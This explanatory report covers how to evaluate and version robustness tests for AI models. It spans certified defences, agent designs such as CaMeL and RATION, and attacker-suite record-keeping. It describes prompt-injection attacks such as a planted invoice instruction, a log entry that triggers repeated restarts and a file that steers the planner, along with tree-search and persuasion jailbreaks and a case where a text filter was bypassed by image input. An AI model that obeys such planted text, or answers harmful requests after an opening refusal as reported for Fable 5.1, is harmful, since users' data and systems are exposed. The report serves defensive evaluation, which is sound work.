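If the noise has a σ of 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 90% of a picture's noisy copies are labelled "panda", then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. After an alteration of length 0.20, at least 68% of noisy copies are still labelled "panda", and after any alteration shorter than 0.32, more than half are. These bounds hold for any present or future attacker, even one with the network's weights and unlimited computing power.

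Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample, using much the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.95. The reasoning is sound here because the designer chose the noise and can draw from it independently as often as necessary, whereas Trajectory Labs had no known distribution of attacks to sample. The theorem then turns a statement about random noise into one about the worst alteration, which sampling alone can't do.

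The guaranteed radius is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, and changing each by one step out of 255 produces an alteration of length 1.5. The panda alteration was about that size, so it falls well outside both radii above, although nobody can see it. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the network worse at recognising pictures. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label for 49% of test pictures against all alterations shorter than 0.5.

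The guarantee also covers only the kind of change it was derived for. Rotating a picture slightly can alter many pixels by a lot, so a guarantee against small pixel changes may not cover it. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the approach to an attacker who changes labels in the training data, but each such extension needs its own noise and measure of distance. This kind of guarantee is harder to apply to language models, because an attacker who may write anything isn't confined to a small distance from some original text.

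### Restricting what an agent can do

Designers of agents can instead guarantee that certain actions won't happen, whatever the model reads. CaMeL, a design that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, splits the work between two models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a planning model turns the user's request into a program that fixes the steps and the tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but can't influence the order of the steps. Ordinary software runs the program, tags each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before the agent acts.

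Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The program opens the file, gets the amount and account number from the quarantined model, and makes the payment. If the invoice also contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the email isn't sent, because the program has no email step. A more persuasive instruction wouldn't help the attacker, since the planning model never reads it.

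An attacker who can edit the invoice can still change the account number. The program will then run as written but pay the wrong person, unless a policy requires account numbers to come from a trusted source. Much of CaMeL's protection therefore depends on its policies.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded when the agent used a model called MiMo-v2.5. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer ordinary tasks. The drop was much smaller in CaMeL's original evaluation, where it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

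The rerun also revealed a way around the separation between the two models. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model complied by writing a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. Without policy checks, this gave the file's author the control that CaMeL is supposed to withhold.

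The guarantee does not cover some harms. A planted sentence can still make a summary false, because producing a summary is what the user asked for. Information can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. If a program fetches a web page once for every unread message, the page's owner learns the number of messages without seeing any data. The CaMeL paper demonstrates leaks of this general kind.

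The tags are reliable only if the system trusts the right text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* points out that nearly all such systems treat the user's own message as trusted, so if a user pastes in a stranger's text, the system trusts that too. Agents that pass work to each other create a similar gap. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an email agent's planning model reads the injected instruction directly, so the attacker can again redirect the agent and steal private data.

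Tests of these defences against attackers who adapt to them are still scarce. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that most of the impressive results for CaMeL and similar defences come from fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of evidence that had made filters look strong. In the paper's own experiment, an adaptive attack failed to weaken Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. Progent cut the success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%.

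That result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template with no optimisation, and the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that may have been too weak to carry out a more elaborate plan. Unlike CaMeL, Progent also lets a language model write the policy, which gives an attacker another target.

Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that allowed actions cause together. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to restart a service. A planted log entry causes the agent to restart it repeatedly, which keeps the service offline even though each restart is allowed. RATION therefore also limits totals, such as the number of actions that change something, based on what similar tasks needed in the past.

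On DTap, where an autonomous agent wrote the attacks, RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On three other benchmarks the rate was at most 1.4%. The DTap attacks come with the benchmark and weren't designed to target RATION, yet they still succeeded about one time in six. Limits learned from past behaviour can let through any attack that resembles normal activity.

### How cryptographers handle the same problem

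Cryptographers can't prove that the codes protecting bank transfers are unbreakable either. They estimate a system's strength from the best attack anyone knows, so a better attack lowers the estimate just as it lowers a robustness score. These estimates are still more reliable than a report that "no attack succeeded", because they come with explicit assumptions and large margins.

Lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, is based on regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about these grids seem extremely hard to solve, even after decades of work by mathematicians. Designers prove that breaking an idealised version of their system would require solving one of these problems. An attacker, however clever, must therefore solve that problem or find a flaw in how someone built the system. No comparable proof exists for a model trained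 to resist injections, and breaking one takes only a convincing paragraph that nobody has tried.

An ordinary 128-bit key has a large security margin. Trying every key takes 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need around ten trillion years, and an attack a million times faster would still take ten million. By contrast, when Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded, it typically needed no more than about a hundred queries, so the defences it beat had no such margin.

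Well-studied assumptions sometimes fail outright. SIKE, an encryption scheme, had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for quantum-resistant standards. In 2022, Castryck and Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on one processor core. Years of failed attacks had been real evidence that SIKE was secure, even though it wasn't.

A better algorithm can also remove much of a margin without making the problem easy. The number of steps in a quasi-polynomial algorithm, for instance, grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^n = 2^1024 steps, and a quasi-polynomial one 2^((log₂ n)²) = 2^100.

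Even then, cryptographers can work out which lattice systems are affected by comparing the problems the new algorithm solves with the named problem and stated sizes that each standard's security depends on. Nobody could do the same for auto mode after Rehberger's post, because the 72 scenarios were not based on a stated assumption that could be checked against his attack. The only way to learn how many other tasks were exposed was to attack those too.

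## How should attacker suites be versioned, and when should they be run again?

An attacker suite is a recorded set of attacks, attacker models, settings and budgets that a tester can run again. Readers can compare two robustness scores only if they know which suite produced each. Version numbers help them tell whether a score fell because the target got weaker or because the test got harder.

### What to record

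The table lists what a record should cover, with example entries for a prompt injection test from September 2026. The details come from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report Anthropic published with the model.

| Item | Entry for this test |
|---|---|
| Attacker and version | Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in the older of two versions |
| Attacker's preparation | Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on the same scenarios, then ran it unchanged |
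| Access | Plants text in material that a coding agent reads |
| Budget | 200 attempts per scenario |
| Target and settings | Final version of Claude Fable 5.1, with thinking on |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters on, passing some requests to Claude Opus 4.8; injection filter off |
| Test cases | 40 coding scenarios |
| Judge | Not described |
| Date | September 2026 |
| Result | 9.26% of attempts succeeded, breaking 31 of 40 scenarios |

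This is more than most published scores come with, but to repeat the test, another lab would still need the attacker's code and weights, the scenarios and the rule for judging success.

Small settings can change scores substantially. Gray Swan found that its earlier runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had used thinking, because Anthropic's interface had started turning it on by default. In July, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in the computer-use test appeared to succeed 0.39% of the time without thinking and 0.54% with it. In the corrected test, they succeeded 3.57% of the time without thinking and 0.18% with it. The same mistake affected the July coding figures for Opus 5, so those can't be used to tell whether thinking helps.

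The record also needs a definition of an attempt, because the success rate depends on what is counted. In the public hijacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants made 271,588 attempts but sent only 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those sent for judging. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. When CAISI repeated five agent-hijacking attacks 25 times each, their average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The direction of the scale varies as well. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a score where higher is better, while Anthropic reports attack success rates, where lower is better.

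Safeguards need their own entry because they can change the result more than the model does. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against the same automated attacker under three conditions. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the newer ones.

Naming the safeguard isn't enough, because how much it blocks can depend on the form in which it receives the request. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put a text filter in front of two open-weight models and counted the refusals from each, which were easy to tell apart because the filter replaces the reply with a fixed message. When the harmful request arrived as a picture, the filter blocked none of 100, and every refusal came from the model. When the request arrived as encoded text, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and accounted for 41–45% of refusals. In a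 third version, the test software gave the filter the original, unencoded request. The filter then blocked 98, and attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%.

No deployed filter would receive that plain request, so the third result is an artefact of the test. Testers could easily produce it by accident, because the public test software that Zhang and colleagues examined keeps only one version of each prompt and can't store what the attacker sent separately from what the attacker wanted. A record should therefore include the exact text each safeguard received.

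The test software should be versioned too. CAISI fixed errors in AgentDojo's scenarios and added tasks such as running a program from an untrusted address, so scores from its copy aren't interchangeable with scores from the original. The US government's data catalogue lists the copy as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), with a permanent identifier. The code behind that identifier can still change, so a tester should also record the exact revision.

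### Running the new suite on the old target

Suppose a developer tests a model with suite 1 and gets an attack success rate of 10%. The developer's new model gets 2% on the same suite. By then attackers have improved, so the developer builds suite 2, and the new model gets 12% on it. A reader who sees 10% for the old model and 12% for the new one will conclude that the new model is slightly worse.

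Running suite 2 on the old model gives 40%.

| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| **Suite 1** | 10% | 2% |
| **Suite 2** | 40% | 12% |

Each row compares the two targets fairly, and in both rows the new one does better. Each column shows how much stronger the attacks became. The diagonal comparison, 10% with 12%, is misleading, but it is all readers get if each model's report contains only the tests that were current at its release.

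The two rows also agree on the size of the improvement if one compares odds. In suite 1 the odds of a successful attack fall from 0.111 to 0.020, a factor of 5.4. In suite 2 they fall from 0.667 to 0.136, a factor of 4.9. Percentage points would suggest that the improvement was 8 points in one suite and 28 in the other. (The odds won't always agree this well, and a large disagreement would suggest that the new model resists some kinds of attack much better than others.)

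Anthropic's September card reports that Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks, and ran both the old and new versions on the same four models. The figures are for models with thinking on and no injection filter.

| Target | Older Shade, attempts | Older Shade, scenarios | Newer Shade, attempts | Newer Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
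| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

In July, Anthropic reported 0.56% for Opus 5. The September card reports 56.87% for Fable 5.1 against a newer attacker. It also gives a result for Opus 5 against that attacker, without which a reader could have concluded that the new model was about 100 times easier to hijack.

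Unlike in the invented example, the two suites rank the models in opposite orders. Opus 5 was well ahead of Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and well behind it against the newer one. The newer attacker's results are the better guide to worst-case robustness, since it found far more successful attacks. But no single number can summarise how Opus 5 compares with Fable 5.1, and a developer who had dropped either attacker would have reported a misleadingly clear ranking.

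### A point release that seemed to get weaker

A developer that has both targets may still leave one of the four cells empty. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the point release Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. In the tree search attack, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, the model rewrites the request once, using tactics such as an appeal to authority, and never sees the target's reply.

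| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The pooled rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then tripled. The last three rows show that the pattern differs between the two attacks.

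Fable 5 returned an empty reply to nearly half of the attempts, and a judge can't find anything harmful in an empty reply. Among attempts that did get a reply, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from returning empty replies. With persuasion, however, Fable 5.1 was nearly 14 times as vulnerable as Fable 5 even among attempts that got a reply.

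For someone worried about misuse, an empty reply counts as a successful defence, so 5.02% is the right figure for how often tree search worked on Fable 5. The replies-only rate is useful for guessing what would happen if the developer made the model less inclined to refuse, which users of an overcautious model usually want. The replies-only rates aren't directly comparable across the three models, because the models answered different prompts, and Fable 5 may have answered mainly the mildest-looking ones.

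The pooled rate also doesn't show an improvement in one category. The success rate of tree search on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, while that of persuasion on requests about crime and fraud rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

The comparison's main weakness is that the attacker changed along with the target. Franco attacked the first two models with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B altered to stop refusing requests, and Fable 5.1 with a similarly altered Qwen3.8-27B. Nobody has run the newer attacker on Fable 5, so the table has no counterpart to the 40% result in the invented example.

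Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates about equally for both attacks and couldn't have made the model safer on child safety. The second argument is good evidence that the target changed. The first is weaker because a persuasion attack gets only one try, so the quality of the attacker's writing may matter more there than in tree search, where a poor first draft can be improved. Franco accepts that the size of the change is uncertain and defends only its direction. That seems about right, though even the direction would be more certain with the missing run.

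### What happens when the judge changes

Franco's results also show how much the measured success rate depends on the judge. The first version of the study used three judge models and counted an attack as successful if two agreed. One judge marked nearly every attack as successful, so an attack needed only one more vote. The revised version uses five judges and requires four votes. On the same 7,826 requests, tree search's success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 11.51% to 8.52%. Readers who didn't know the judges had changed could mistake this drop for a safety improvement.

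A stricter rule lowers every model's rate, but by different amounts.

| Votes needed, out of five | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule. Opus 4.8 is the weakest model if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest otherwise.

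Franco could produce this table without rerunning any attacks because the study kept every judge's verdict. Testers should also keep the target's full replies, so that when a better judge becomes available they can re-score old results with it and publish both figures. They need the full replies because the opening of a reply can be misleading. In a sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

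Franco's judges assessed only the attempts that a quicker scoring model had already flagged, so re-scoring can remove false alarms but can't find successes that the first scorer missed.

### Why keep attacks that no longer work?

Programmers keep a regression test for every bug they have fixed, because later changes sometimes bring the bug back. Old attacks can serve the same purpose for a model. The success rate of persuasion attacks had fallen to 0.42% by Fable 5, so a developer might reasonably have dropped them as solved and missed the later rise to 7.63%.

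Stored attacks are easy to replay, and a pass means that a known weakness hasn't returned. It provides little evidence about new attacks, and even less if the developer has trained the model on the stored ones. The attacker itself is worth keeping as well as its old output, since a model may have learned to recognise particular wordings and still fail on new ones made by the same method.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, adds results from new attacks without losing old ones. It runs the same AutoAttack test on every defence. If someone submits an attack that reduces a listed defence's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack score. It generally excludes defences that behave randomly, have no usable gradient or run an optimisation while classifying, because a fixed set of attacks tests them poorly.

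This works because the networks on the leaderboard don't change, so an altered image that fools one counts against it permanently. A hosted language model may change next month, and stored attacks that worked on it would then have to be run again.

Old tests also become less useful for comparing models. Anthropic used to report results on a Gray Swan benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming), but its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Such a test is saturated, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between good models. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, the set of human-written attacks on which GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than on OpenAI's own test. The July 2026 version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

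The September version grew to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic labels the two versions "Q1 2026" and "Q1+Q2 2026". Readers need these labels because the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% on the first version and 4.8% on the second. Harder attacks may explain the rise, but the September test also ran with misuse filters that hand some requests to an older model, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

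The new benchmark may soon stop being useful for testing Anthropic's own models. Within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.3% of coding attacks, none of the tool-use attacks and 4.1% of computer-use attacks. The benchmark still separates developers well, since the best model from another company failed 9.2% of the time and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

Dropping a saturated test from the headline figures is sensible, but a developer can keep running it privately and report the score only if it gets worse. This takes little effort and would catch a regression.

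### Attackers trained on older models

Training Shade on earlier Claude models and running it unchanged on new ones saves money and gives every new model the same test, but it also tends to make the new models look more robust than they are.

Suppose that attacks aimed directly at the old and new models would each succeed 30% of the time, so the two are equally robust. An attacker trained on the old model achieves its 30% there. If only half of its attacks carry over, it achieves 15% on the new model, and the developer seems to have halved the risk. In general, if a share t of the attacks' strength carries over,

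apparent ratio = t × true ratio,

where each ratio is the new model's success rate divided by the old one's. With t at 0.5, a new model that is really 1.5 times as easy to break has an apparent ratio of 0.75 and looks a quarter safer.

CAISI reports that in the hijacking contest, attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but the reverse was much less common. If each generation of models is more robust than the last, an attacker trained on the previous generation is likely to transfer poorly to the current one.

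The September results may contain an example. With the newer Shade, Anthropic's misuse filter sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those requests and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This could be because Fable 5.1 is that much more robust, because the attacks work better on older models like Opus 4.8, or because the filter sent the most aggressive attacks to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5.1 the weak ones.

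Shade also practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, which creates an opposite bias because its success rates may be lower on scenarios it hasn't seen. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

The IPI benchmark has the reverse problem. Its attacks come from contests in which people tailor attacks to the models they face, so those models look worse than models that weren't included. In July, Anthropic warned readers that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable for this reason. In September, it reported only models that the contests hadn't targeted. That made the ranking fairer but removed some older models, which readers need to follow progress over time. Gray Swan could keep them by recording which model each attack was developed on and excluding those attacks from that model's score.

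The best remedy is to attack the new target directly. CAISI did this in its January 2025 test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI measured these attacks on held-back tasks, which avoided both of Shade's biases. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, so they weren't just tuned to one office. The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but CAISI didn't publish a result for the new attacks on the earlier version, so we don't know whether the upgraded model would also have resisted those better.

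Human testers can also attack a new model directly. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a public contest with rewards for breaking the latest model, but the contest for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card came out.

### When to test again

An old result becomes unreliable when a stronger public model is released, a new attack method appears or the target changes. Each of these events requires a different amount of work, and so does switching to a new judge.

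| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| A stronger model is available to attackers | The existing attack methods with the new attacker model, on cases that nothing has broken yet |
| Someone publishes a new attack method | The new method, adapted to the target, on the same unbroken cases |
| The target, its settings or its safeguards | All stored attacks first, then a fresh adaptive attack |
| The judge | Nothing new; re-score the stored replies |

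The first two rows save money because a broken case stays broken while the target is unchanged. If earlier attackers broke 20 of 100 cases, a new one only has to try the other 80. In a larger suite, a small trial can show whether trying all the unbroken cases is worthwhile. If the new attacker would break 5% of them, trying a random 60 gives about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Changes to the target are easy to miss because the model itself may stay the same. Opus 5 scored 0.56% against the older Shade in July and 2.68% in September, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. The September test included the misuse filter, which sent 57% of the requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had no such rerouting and broke in 7 of 40 scenarios both times.

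The effect was even larger for Fable 5, where the filter passed on 99% of requests and 9.70% of attacks worked. In July, 0.45% of attacks had worked against Mythos 5 without the filter. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. So a safeguard against cyber misuse seems to have made the system about 20 times as easy to hijack in this test, which a developer who re-tested only after retraining would have missed.

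In its February 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan before release how to keep assessing the safeguards afterwards. The principles are advisory, and the developer decides what evidence is enough.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities and new developments that undermine earlier evaluations. A much stronger public attacker model could well count as such a development.

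Signatories also agree to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have stayed the same. This exception makes sense for most risks but works poorly for robustness, because attackers can improve while the model doesn't change. A signatory would then have to rely on the more general duty to notice that an old evaluation was no longer useful.

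Six months is also a long time at the current pace of model releases. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. The organisers of the hijacking contest plan to update their benchmark every quarter, which is closer to that pace. A fixed schedule is still useful as a backstop, because people can miss the events that should trigger a new run.

### Cost, secrecy and comparisons over time

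Rerunning every attack is expensive. Franco wanted to run a third adaptive attack on Fable 5.1 but gave up when the credits for it ran out, and didn't run static attacks on that model either. Franco had made 46,956 static attempts against each of two other models, with 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. A random sample of 1,000 attempts would have been enough for a regression test. On Opus 4.8, the sample would produce about two successes at the old rate and about 80 if the rate had jumped to 8%.

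The number of runs needed to compare versions grows quickly. A developer with ten releases and ten suites would need 100 runs to test every release with every suite. The developer can get most of the benefit from 28 runs by running each new suite on the new release and the one before, and the previous suite on the new release. This fills in all four cells of the two-suite table for each pair of neighbouring releases. Comparisons between releases far apart remain unreliable, because small errors accumulate along the chain and, as Shade showed, two suites can rank the same models differently.

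Both targets should be tested with the suite at about the same time. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the same measurements later, the attack success rates had moved by up to 10 percentage points, although nobody had deliberately changed the test. Outsiders can't test both models once a company withdraws the old one. Open-weight models are useful because anyone can keep a copy and run each new suite on it. If the attack success rate on a stored model rises from 15% to 50%, the new suite is clearly harder, though not necessarily by the same amount for every other model.

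Secrecy is the hardest of these problems. Publishing working attacks helps criminals and lets developers train on the test, but withholding them forces outsiders to trust the tester. The hijacking contest's organisers compromised by publishing the scenarios, the test software and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. They kept most of the other attacks private and offered to run the full benchmark on request. The British and American government institutes received everything, so at least two outside bodies can check the results.

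Developers also received the attacks on their own models, to help them improve. That is probably good for users, but it weakens the benchmark if a later version contains some of the same attacks. A tester can guard against this by withholding some attacks from everyone, including the developer, and replacing them once they have been used.

A tester can also publish a private suite's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing useful about the attacks. If the tester later shares the suite with an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the suite behind the published score, and that nobody removed the attacks that made a favoured model look bad.
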